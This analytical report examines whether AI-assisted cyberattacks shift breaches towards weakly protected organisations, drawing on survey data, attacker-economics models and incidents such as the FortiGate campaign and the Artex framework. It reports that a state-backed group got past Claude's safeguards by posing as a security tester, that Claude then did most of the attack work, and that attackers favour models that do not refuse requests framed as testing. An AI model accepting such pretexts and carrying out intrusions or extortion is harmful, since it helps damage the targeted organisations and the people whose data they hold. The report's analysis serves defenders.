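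In the survey, 7% of large businesses reported ransomware, against 1% of businesses overall. Victims can hardly overlook a ransom demand, which should make this a good comparison, but the question covers any device "targeted" with ransomware. A large firm whose software blocked an attempt may therefore answer yes, while a small firm may never know that anyone tried. Only 155 large businesses took part, so the 7% is about 11 firms.

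Publicity has a similar effect on Cyentia's figures, which include only incidents made public through sources such as disclosures, company filings and lawsuits. A listed company has to report some incidents that a family firm can keep private.

Large organisations probably suffer more breaches even after allowing for all this. A company with a thousand employees has a hundred times as many inboxes as one with ten, and an attacker may need to fool only one person. The larger company also has more money to extort. Neither reason depends on the company being poorly protected.

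### Small does not mean weakly protected

In Britain, larger businesses are on average better protected:

| | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| 14-day update policy | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| All five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |

Even so, size is a poor guide to which security controls any one organisation has. About 43% of micro businesses require multi-factor login, and 27% of large businesses don't report a policy of installing updates within 14 days. The 24% of businesses with all five controls amount to roughly 340,000, nearly all of them micro or small, because there are so few larger ones. The survey answers are also self-reported, and a large business can truthfully report a control that is missing from part of its network.

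Protection doesn't always rise with size either. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, plots security preparedness scores from a risk-modelling company against firms' revenue. Mid-sized firms score lower than both small and large ones, especially in finance. One plausible reason is that mid-sized firms have outgrown simple systems but can't yet afford a large security team.

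Trends by firm size therefore shouldn't be read as trends by how well protected firms are. Cyentia found that the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled since 2008 for firms with under $100 million in revenue, and has fallen for those with over $100 billion. (The report gives the fall as a third in one place and 50% in another.) Attackers may have turned to easier victims, but Cyentia also suggests that bigger security budgets and stricter regulation may have protected the largest firms. It says its data can't show which explanation is right. Small firms also aren't doing worse in every dataset. In the UK survey, the share of micro businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1% in two years.

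Differences in size also make it harder to measure whether protection works. The best protected British businesses report the most cyber crime. The invented figures below show how size can produce this pattern even when good protection halves the breach rate among both small and large organisations.

| | Weakly protected: breaches (rate) | Well protected: breaches (rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small organisations | 16 of 800 (2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
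| 1,000 large organisations | 36 of 300 (12%) | 42 of 700 (6%) |
| All 2,000 | 52 of 1,100 (4.7%) | 44 of 900 (4.9%) |

The benefit of good protection disappears in the combined figures because most well protected organisations are large, and large organisations have more breaches anyway. A useful study has to compare organisations of similar size.

### Studies that link security measures to breaches

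In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an outsider could predict breaches without an organisation's cooperation. They collected 258 measurements of organisations' networks, including signs of mismanagement, such as misconfigured DNS servers, and records of spam, phishing and scanning coming from the network. They trained a statistical model on these measurements and tested it against more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. The model flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those that didn't.

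If 2% of organisations have an incident in a year, the model would flag 18 of the 20 victims in every thousand organisations and 98 of the 980 others. By the formula above, a flagged organisation would be about 70 times as likely to have an incident as an unflagged one. That is impressive prediction, but it doesn't mean that poor security multiplies the risk by 70. A network that sends out spam often has infected computers already, so the model is partly detecting past intrusions. It was also trained on public incidents, which are biased towards organisations whose incidents become known.

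Insurers and brokers can compare individual security measures. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan matched its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Clients that applied secure settings to their systems automatically were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Clients that patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have one, and those that used multi-factor login for all remote and administrator access were only 1.4 times less likely. The clients described their own security, so they may have overstated it. Companies that automate their settings also probably have other good security measures, which would account for some of the sixfold difference.

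The most striking figure comes from the British government, which says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. That would make the relative risk of a claim without the controls about 12. But organisations choose whether to get the certificate, and interviews in the UK survey show that those that do can differ in many other ways from those that don't. Some businesses wanted it because clients asked for it, and one charity said insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without it. A large manufacturer couldn't qualify because its machines run on old software. Companies like that may have more breaches for several reasons, some of which would remain even with a certificate.

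The comparison could also make the controls look less useful than they are. Only 5% of businesses hold the certificate, but 24% report having the controls, so if the comparison is between certified and uncertified firms, many of the uncertified ones are well protected too. Still, the controls alone are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference, because many breaches begin in ways that they don't address.

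Chubb credits its clients' better security for a large fall in claims across all sizes between 2020 and 2022. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so the fall may also reflect changes in attackers' habits or in the kinds of client that Chubb was willing to insure.

### How much likelier a weakly protected organisation is to suffer a breach

The earlier estimate that basic security could have prevented 20% to 74% of Mandiant's cases provides a check on these studies. If two similar organisations face the same attacks, and basic security stops a fraction *f* of breaches, the organisation with none of it is 1/(1 − *f*) times as likely to be breached as the one with all of it. This relative risk is 1.25 at the low end of the estimate and 3.8 at the high end.

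A more realistic minimum is 1.5, since multi-factor login alone was associated with a factor of 1.4 in Marsh McLennan's data. The maximum could rise to about 5 if it included intruders whom basic measures stop after they have got in. But organisations miss machines and make exceptions, so few get the full benefit of these measures. If patching and multi-factor login work independently, multiplying Marsh McLennan's factors for them gives a combined factor of 2.8.

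A defensible range is therefore 1.5 to 5, with a best guess of about 3, for organisations of similar size in the same industry. This range describes conditions up to 2025 and reflects both how often attackers try and how often they succeed. If Murphy and Stone are right that many weakly protected firms have escaped breaches because they weren't worth attacking, those firms' current breach rate understates how easy they would be to breach.

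The range of relative risks can be converted into shares of victims. In the UK survey, 41% of businesses had acted on at least five of the ten areas in the government's security guidance, so roughly 60% of organisations might count as weakly protected. If protection were unrelated to size, weakly protected organisations would make up 69% of victims at a relative risk of 1.5, 82% at 3 and 88% at 5.

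## How cheaper attacks change whom attackers choose

The relative risk of about 3 reflects the attacks that criminals found worth making up to 2025. If AI makes attacks cheaper, criminals will target organisations they used to ignore, and the relative risk could rise or fall depending on which organisations those are.

Long before AI was much use to criminals, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) studied how attackers choose targets. They asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though most neglect basic security. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, most users would be harmed, because nearly everyone has a weak link. Their paper, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argues that mass attackers have to make a profit on average. The name of a customer's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's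 dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

There are also too few attackers to target every user individually. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley writes that even if two million people lived off cybercrime, the two billion internet users of the time would have outnumbered them a thousand to one.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. A scalable attack, such as a spam campaign, costs hardly more against two million people than against one million. A non-scalable attack takes some effort for each target, so attacking twice as many costs twice as much.

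Mass attacks reach far more people than personal ones. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each target at the minimum wage could reach 386 people. Tailored emails do work better: in an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for one tailored to them. But a success rate 4.5 times as high can't make up for reaching almost a million times fewer people. Personalising the spam would have been profitable only if it added no more than a few thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email, which ruled out human labour.

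Attackers who put effort into each target therefore need victims who are identifiable and worth much more than average. Few people are worth that much, since a small number of very rich people pull average wealth up so far that fewer than 2% of Americans exceed it. So most people never face most kinds of attack, however careless they are. Valuable companies are easier to identify because a company's size is usually public.

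AI can automate work that used to take a person's time, such as researching a target or adapting an attack to a particular network. This lets attackers scale some attacks that they couldn't before.

### When an attack is worth making

For a criminal after money, an attack on a given target pays if

chance of success × gain from success > cost of trying.

The attacker pays the cost whether or not the attack works. The invented figures below show how the condition applies to three firms.

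| Firm | Chance of success | Gain from success | Average gain per attempt | Worth attacking at a cost of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, weakly protected | 10% | $5,000 | $500 | $100 or $20 |
| Small, well protected | 1% | $5,000 | $50 | $20 |
| Large, well protected | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,000, $100 or $20 |

Suppose there are 1,000 firms of each kind, and attackers try every worthwhile target once. When an attack costs $1,000, they breach 10 large firms, none of them weakly protected. At $100, they also breach 100 small, weakly protected firms, which now make up 91% of victims. At $20, they also breach 10 small, well protected firms, and the weakly protected share falls to 83%.

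Concentration may therefore be temporary. As costs fall, attackers first reach the small firms that are easy to breach, then those that are harder to breach. The reversal is sharper among small firms than in the overall shares. When an attack costs $100, good protection keeps a small firm completely safe because nobody tries to breach it, but at $20 it only makes a breach ten times less likely.

Nobody knows where real attack costs fall on this scale, and they vary by type of attack. But attackers do breach small, well-protected firms, so some attacks must already be cheap enough to use against them.

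AI can change the other two terms as well. If an attack costs $100, the small, well protected firm becomes worth attacking once AI raises the chance of success from 1% to just over 2%. This target uplift would broaden the range of victims without any fall in costs.

### Telling good targets from bad

Real attackers don't know the chance of success or the gain in advance. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats their problem as one of false alarms: each unprofitable target they try wastes money. If only 1% of targets are profitable, attacking everyone pays only when the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Otherwise the attacker has to sort the targets first. (This is Herley's answer to the question in his title. An absurd story puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less time on people who won't pay.)

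In one of Herley's examples, an attacker faced with one profitable and one unprofitable target can tell which is which 90% of the time. Suppose that 1% of targets are profitable and that a success brings in ten times the cost of an attempt. The attacker then does best by attacking 1.6% of targets, including about a third of the profitable ones. If the cost of an attempt falls to a tenth, the attacker does best by attacking 19% of targets, including 82% of the profitable ones. Attempts grow twelvefold, but successes grow only 2.4-fold. The growth in attempted attacks could therefore greatly exaggerate the growth in breaches.

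Helping attackers choose between targets has a different effect from making attacks cheaper. Attackers who can see which firms are well protected can skip them, which tends to concentrate attacks on weaker firms, and signs of weak protection are often visible from outside a network. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to help attackers combine scattered information about targets, but doubts that it will improve much on existing methods. Simple scans of the whole internet already find vulnerable systems. An attacker can also start on a target and give up if it proves difficult, losing little time on a well protected firm before moving to the next.

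### The argument from obscurity

Murphy and Stone apply this kind of economics to their "trailing-edge" organisations. Most stages of an attack used to need a skilled person. Such people were scarce, partly because legal software jobs pay well and partly because some feared arrest, so many badly protected firms escaped notice. Murphy and Stone call this a form of "security by obscurity". They argue that AI ends this protection by running much of the attack itself, coaching novices and hiding the clues that lead police to the culprit.

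The claim that skilled labour was scarce is well supported. Murphy and Stone cite research on the ransomware group Conti, which had unfilled jobs that required considerable training, and a RAND study in which turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. But a labour shortage limits only the attacks that depend on skilled work. WannaCry spread from machine to machine without anyone choosing the victims, and automated scans could already find an unpatched server on the internet, even if it belonged to an obscure firm.

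It is less clear that obscurity explains why these firms spend so little on security. Murphy and Stone infer that managers don't expect an attack, or much damage from one, and think this was broadly reasonable before AI. They also mention other reasons, such as office politics and customers bearing much of the harm. These reasons fit Equifax, their main example, much better. The company held records on about half the American population, its competitor Experian had already suffered a breach of similar size, and its attackers worked for the Chinese state, so the attack didn't have to be profitable.

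When Murphy and Stone wrote in August 2025, the claim that AI can replace skilled labour was partly a forecast. They cited tests in which models broke into vulnerable systems unaided in a "non-negligible proportion of cases". One of them had also used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from public descriptions of the flaws and the software's change history. Models have improved so much since then that this claim is now the part of the argument least likely to be wrong.

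The claim about hidden culprits is the weakest part of the argument. Lohn points out that investigators also follow motives, servers and money. An extortionist, for example, still has to collect a payment even if someone else or an AI wrote the code. Lohn adds that AI may help investigators connect the evidence.

Murphy and Stone's conclusion about victims holds only if attackers soon run out of lucrative large targets. When skilled labour is scarce, a gang attacks its best targets and leaves other profitable ones alone. With more labour, it also attacks the next most profitable targets, which may be well protected. In the example above, a large, well protected firm is worth 20 times as much per attempt as a small, weakly protected one. Attackers probably will run out of lucrative large targets soon, since large firms are a tiny fraction of all businesses and criminals were already breaching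 plenty of small ones before AI. It is therefore reasonable to expect more attacks on small, weakly protected firms. Whether these firms become a larger *share* of victims depends on how many small, well protected ones also become worth attacking.

### Many attempts against layered defences

Cheap attacks also let criminals target the same organisation repeatedly. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models these repeated attempts. Repetition adds little for a worm or a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), because the attempts are all alike and a defence that stops one usually stops the rest. AI could make repetition more useful by making every attempt different.

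Suppose an organisation has *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*, and an attacker has to get past all of them. A single attempt then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, and the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᴺ.

If each defence fails 10% of the time, a firm with one defence has a 10% risk, like the weakly protected firm in the earlier example, and a firm with two has a 1% risk, like the well protected one.

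| Independent attempts | One defence | Two defences | Four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 1% |

After one attempt, the firm with a single defence is ten times as likely to have suffered a breach as the firm with two. After 100 attempts it is only 1.6 times as likely, because its risk can't rise above 100%. Repeated attempts therefore favour broadening if defences stay as they are. But Lohn's main result is that organisations able to add defences can catch up easily, because each extra defence offsets a tenfold increase in attempts.

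The result is less encouraging if attackers learn, so that a defence stays broken once they get past it. Doubling the number of defences then only doubles the number of attempts needed, and the defender has to notice the intruder before the intruder breaks the last defence. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face an organisation with 15 defences, each of which takes 20 attempts to break on average. If the organisation notices 5% of attempts, the chance that any attacker gets through is less than 5%.

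The outcome is very sensitive to those numbers. By the same formula, an organisation with ten such defences would be almost certain to suffer a breach, as would one that had all 15 but noticed only 1% of attempts. Breaches would therefore be sharply concentrated among organisations with weaker defences, including some that have basic security. A firm can have all the core basic measures and still fall well short of what Lohn's example requires, because there are few of them, backups don't keep anyone out, and none involves watching for intruders.

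Real networks differ from the model in important ways. Lohn notes that some exposed web services have few lines of defence between the attacker and the data. Several defences can also fail at once, as when a caller persuades the help desk to reset an administrator's login. But the model also leaves out an effect that helps defenders, because fixing a hole after one attack shuts out everyone else who was using it.

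### AI's help to small defenders

AI can also make organisations harder to breach, and small ones have the most to gain. The standard US guidance on securing information systems runs to almost 500 pages. Lohn (2025) observes that much of the work it describes is not especially difficult, but there is too much of it for a small organisation. If expert-level AI became widely available, every organisation could configure its defences about as well as the best large companies do. Small organisations might even become harder to breach than large ones, because they have fewer systems to protect.

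In the example of the three firms, a small firm that used AI to cut an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1% would no longer be worth attacking if an attack cost $100, but it still would be if an attack cost $20.

Murphy and Stone doubt that the firms most in need of this help will get it soon. Software makers already write patches fairly quickly. For 96.9% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported, they had a fix ready before the team's disclosure deadline. The delay comes at the firms that have to install the patches, and someone must adapt any new tool to each firm's network. AI could have found the server that Equifax forgot, but Equifax might have been slow to adopt it, since the company had already spent two years on a security modernisation plan without meeting several of its main aims. Lohn sees similar obstacles, including approvals, restarts and the fear of a faulty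 update like the one from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024.

Which organisations benefit most from defensive AI depends largely on how they get it. Tools that need skilled staff will go first to organisations that are already well protected, which would widen the gap between them and the rest. Cloud suppliers install improvements to their software themselves, so even the least attentive customers get them. A five-person firm that keeps everything in the cloud may therefore gain more from AI than a mid-sized manufacturer that runs its own ageing servers.

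*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its simple model of attacks that use undiscovered software flaws, extra investment favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each independently find the same percentage of them. The attacker can use only those the defender missed.

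| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

If AI raises both sides' efforts, organisations near the top of the table become less safe at first and those near the bottom become safer, which would look like concentration. But Murphy and Stone expect most trailing-edge organisations to raise their efforts only after an attack seriously damages them. Until then, a defender who stays at 10% while the attacker goes from 10% to 90% faces 81 usable flaws instead of 9.

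Either way, the calculation applies more directly to software makers than to their customers, since ordinary firms don't search their software for unknown flaws. These firms benefit from the maker's search only when they install the patch. Prompt patching would then matter more than before, because there would be more fixes to install and more attackers able to exploit unpatched flaws.

### Turning access into money

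A break-in earns an extortionist nothing until the victim pays. Herley argues that getting the money is much harder for criminals than people assume. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves with stolen bank passwords need "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers, so the number of mules limited this kind of theft, not the number of stolen passwords. Murphy and Stone estimate that WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in damage but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom payments, or roughly a dollar per infected computer.

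Herley was writing when bank passwords were the most valuable thing attackers could steal from most victims. Ransomware has since made it easier to get money from victims. Negotiating ransoms and laundering the payments still take effort, and AI may not reduce that effort as much as it reduces the effort of breaking in.

Attackers bear these costs only when a break-in succeeds, so the costs reduce the gain from a success rather than raise the cost of an attempt. Suppose that collecting a ransom costs $3,500 per victim. A small firm that pays $5,000 then yields only $1,500. If the firm is weakly protected, an attempt is worth $150 on average, so it remains a target when an attempt costs $100. If it is well protected, an attempt is worth $15, so it is safe even when an attempt costs $20. The value of attacking the large firm hardly changes. These costs could make concentration last longer than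 the first example suggests, because an attempt would have to cost less than $15, rather than $50, before small, well protected firms became worth attacking.

But if a shortage of launderers limited how many payments criminals could process, they would prioritise the biggest ones, and large firms would remain the favoured targets however well protected they were.

AI could also increase what attackers gain from each victim. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) observe that attackers have had to choose between attacking many victims in the same way and tailoring attacks to a few. Ransomware gangs tell every victim to pay or lose their files, because studying each one would take too long. A language model can read everything on a victim's computer and look for whatever that victim would pay most to keep private.

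Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the failed American energy company. Without human help, a model found highly sensitive personal material, including an executive's affair with a colleague. It also found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool, and made fewer mistakes. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, well under a dollar per employee, compared with $1.50 in total for the conventional tool. The researchers expected the price to keep falling. Errors matter little to a criminal, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only about 10% of its value.

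The experiment shows that models can find compromising material, but not how many victims would pay to suppress it. Many ransomware gangs already threaten to publish stolen files, so part of this gain is not new. Still, tailored extortion would make backups, one of the main basic measures, less useful, because they don't stop an attacker from revealing what the files contain. Organisations with good backups have been poor targets for ordinary ransomware, so their value to attackers would rise the most.

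## What the known AI-assisted attacks show about victims and methods

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that an attacker had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The attacker used Claude to help with the break-ins, then to go through the stolen files and tailor the threats and the amounts demanded. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The attacker threatened to publish the data but didn't encrypt it.

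We can test the claim about victims against real cases if we know who the victims were, how the attacker got in, what AI contributed and whether basic security would have stopped the attack. Anthropic described in detail what AI did in the extortion of the 17 organisations, but said little about how well they had protected themselves.

The same gap affects the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The group got round Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing defences. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the American law firm Paul Weiss. AI mainly saved this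 group labour, and the case is poor evidence that AI lets attackers breach organisations they otherwise couldn't. Many of the targets were probably well protected, but state-backed groups were breaching such organisations long before AI could help them.

### The FortiGate campaign

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The break-ins took place between 11 January and 18 February 2026, at a rate of about 15 a day. Firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

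The owners of these firewalls had left the management pages, where administrators change settings, open to the internet without multi-factor login. The attacker scanned for such pages and tried commonly reused passwords. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves.

Each firewall's settings contained more passwords and a map of the network behind it, which the attacker used to move further into that network. In several organisations the attacker copied the entire database of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, a common step before deploying ransomware.

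AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker compensated by using at least two commercial AI models to write tools, plan attacks and suggest commands. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into machines that earlier attempts had failed to breach. AWS says that so many custom tools would normally indicate a well-resourced team.

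Even with AI's help, the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan. The attacker's own notes record repeated failures against patched software and closed-off services. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to a less protected one.

Those notes are unusually valuable because they include failed attacks, which breach statistics leave out. They show an AI-assisted attacker leaving well-protected networks for weaker ones, which is how breaches would become concentrated among poorly protected organisations. They also fit the profit condition, since an attacker with hundreds of easy firewalls to choose from gains little by persisting with a hard one. However, AWS doesn't say how many hardened networks the attacker tried, so the notes can't be used to compare breach rates for well-protected and poorly protected organisations.

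Some of the victims may have been reasonably well protected. The attacker concluded that one confirmed victim's most important systems were "well-protected". That organisation had neglected its firewall but may have had most of the basic measures elsewhere. The number of organisations is also uncertain, because some of the 600 devices were in clusters that suggested either a large network or a company managing firewalls for many clients. A client of such a company could have properly secured everything it managed itself.

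The count of 600 doesn't measure how much AI helped the attacker either. Criminals were scanning for exposed login pages and guessing passwords long before they had language models. AI probably helped more once the attacker was inside, where the work used to demand more skill, though most of the recorded failures also occurred there.

### Artex and the attacks of autumn 2026

The FortiGate attacker assembled a toolkit with AI's help. By the autumn, attackers could download ready-made ones called agentic offensive frameworks, which let an AI model run security-testing tools by itself. Developers build these frameworks for authorised testing, but attackers misuse them. The best known is Artex, which a Chinese security engineer released for free in July 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them.

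The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, reports that attackers have misused Artex since at least August. Criminals and state-backed groups have used it against targets including banks, hospitals, defence companies and law firms. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Artex works with most language models, but attackers mainly choose cheap Chinese ones that don't refuse requests presented as security testing.

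The developer withdrew Artex on 8 October, but it kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that 8,427 Artex control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

Attacks seem to have risen suddenly. By 22 September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with agentic frameworks, mostly Artex. *UK Cyber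 Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruder a foothold for later use.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that, according to NCSC, AI attack frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. They also send so many requests that defenders can easily notice them. The weaknesses and the tools are old, and NCSC says that "cyber security best practice" would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

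NCSC's "nearly everything" is far more than the 20% to 74% of Mandiant's cases that basic security could have prevented. One reason is that best practice covers more than basic security. NCSC's examples of what an AI agent can find in minutes include a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between programs, and an organisation could miss both despite prompt patching and multi-factor login. NCSC is also describing a single kind of attack, whereas Mandiant's cases include deceptive phone calls, dishonest insiders and zero-days. NCSC gives no number of incidents, so outsiders cannot check the proportion.

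The FBI widened its warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), reporting that campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement had begun by October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The FBI named no victims, but days earlier the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

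### Two named targets

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed four weeks later that the attackers had used an AI tool. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes more than ten days of disruption to personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. The Commission didn't name the tool, but Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified it as Artex.

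This may not have been a breach. The Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution, which may explain much of the disruption. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole, but it notified "affected individuals", so the attackers may have reached some data. It hasn't published the entry route.

It is also unclear how many customers were breached in an attack involving ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software. Attackers using Artex compromised its cloud backup service. The FBI's alert says this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts, but the version that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later says it led to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. The number of breached customers could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than two thousand.

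### Japan's breach reports

Only Japan has official statistics that measure the autumn rise. Companies there must report leaks of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The commission received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate therefore rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52.

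The number of separate attacks probably rose less than the number of reports. When attackers breach a cloud provider, every client whose data they reach may have to file its own report, and Nippon.com says such incidents are increasingly common. The figures also go by report date, so some of the October cases may be older break-ins that companies found only because the news prompted them to look. But the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so they miss some victims.

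AI's share of the increase is unknown. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools. AI probably played some part, since the timing fits the spread of Artex and South Korea had a similar wave in the same weeks, as Sim and Teo (2026) describe in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*.

The reports give the number of people affected by each leak, but not how well protected the organisations were. Fewer than 100,000 people were affected in 588 of the 830 cases, and more than a million in 22. Companies that reported possible leaks in late October include the airline ANA, the games publisher Bandai Namco and the owner of the Muji shops. All three are large, but large companies already had higher breach rates before AI.

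News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* offers another explanation for Japan's losses. Foreign attackers used to find Japanese companies difficult to target because of the language, but AI now translates for them. If that is right, AI changed who the victims were by removing a barrier that had protected companies regardless of their security. Careless companies would still suffer most, but the biggest change would be in which countries the victims were in. The explanation works better for deceptive messages and extortion than for the exploitation of exposed servers, which requires little Japanese.

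### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Japan, where the reports don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others.

| Case | Victims or targets | Entry route | What AI contributed | Would basic security have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, disclosed August 2025 | At least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services | Little published | Help with break-ins, choice of data, ransom demands | Unclear |
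| Spying, disclosed November 2025 | About 30 large organisations, few of them breached | Little published | 80–90% of the work | Unclear |
| FortiGate, early 2026 | Owners of over 600 firewalls | Exposed management pages, weak passwords | Planning, tools, scale | Yes |
| Incidents seen by NCSC, autumn 2026 | Organisations in several sectors | Known weaknesses in internet-facing services | Speed, exhaustive search, low cost | Nearly always |
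| South Korean finance, 2026 | Financial institutions holding data on about 67,000 people | Not stated in the FBI's alert | Automation with Artex | Unclear |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | A software supplier and its customers | For customers, their supplier | Automation with Artex | Not by the customers |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Personnel systems | Not published | Reportedly automation with Artex | Unclear |

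The table lists no entry route that attackers lacked before AI. This supports the claim that AI has added little novelty to attack methods, although most rows give little detail about how the attackers got in.

How attackers get in may still be changing. Verizon's figures up to October 2025 showed attackers moving from stolen passwords to software flaws, but the FortiGate attacker used passwords. The infrastructure behind the attacks in the FBI's December notice held scripts for trying common passwords on many accounts. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, says the Artex attackers logged in instead of breaking in, often through access that the organisation had already granted to someone. If these attacks are typical, the share of breaches that begin with credentials could rise again in the 2026 figures.

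### Were the prominent victims weakly protected?

The long list of well-known victims seems to contradict the idea that AI-assisted attackers target organisations that neglect security. One victim, the European Commission, can call on a dedicated cybersecurity team. In October, attackers also hit companies that run platforms for AI developers, and these companies should know more about security than most. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) connects nine such incidents to agentic tools.

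Well-known organisations are not necessarily well protected. Equifax was poorly protected, and the Commission had already disclosed two other incidents in 2026, one involving software from the company Ivanti and one in its cloud systems. But the breach itself does not show that protection was weak. If it did, no case could count against the claim that victims are weakly protected.

The FBI's description of Artex suggests how a well-protected organisation can still fall to a simple attack. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that Artex is good at finding systems that get less attention, such as supplier portals, old services, staff applications and software that departments set up for themselves. Large organisations have many of these. The December notice adds that AI-enabled attacks "rapidly chain together multiple low-level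 misconfigurations". A security team that fixes its most severe problems first might leave all of these misconfigurations until last.

An invented example shows how much exhaustive search could matter. Two large organisations each have 1,000 systems facing the internet. An attacker could get in through 5% of the systems at the weakly protected organisation and 0.5% at the well protected one. A human attacker with time to check 20 systems at random has a 64% chance of finding a way into the first and a 10% chance with the second. An AI agent that checks all 1,000 is almost certain to get into both. The weakly protected organisation goes from being nearly seven times as likely to be breached as the other to being about equally likely, although the attacker has used no new technique and every entry was preventable.

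Exhaustive search makes less difference to small firms, because a person could already check all 20 of a small firm's systems. So this ability, which the NCSC lists among the frameworks' main advantages, should be especially useful against large, well-protected organisations. But those organisations also have defences behind the first system an attacker enters, and staff who may notice an agent making thousands of requests.

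The claim about victims would be wrong if the Commission, the AI platforms and many of the autumn's other victims were each well protected apart from one forgotten server, even though NCSC was right that the attacks were preventable. Published accounts don't describe the victims' defences well enough to tell whether this was the case.

### What incident reports leave out

Careless attackers are over-represented in the evidence. AWS could describe the FortiGate campaign in such detail because the attacker had left plans, stolen settings and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. McCarthy and Ramati could also describe both sides of one attack because the operator's logs had leaked. Such attackers are probably less skilled than average, and less skilled attackers depend more on weakly protected victims. This bias makes attacks look more concentrated on those victims than they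 are.

AI companies also see only the misuse of their own models. Anthropic can ban an account that uses Claude, but it can't observe someone running a Chinese model on a rented server, which is roughly what most Artex attackers seem to do.

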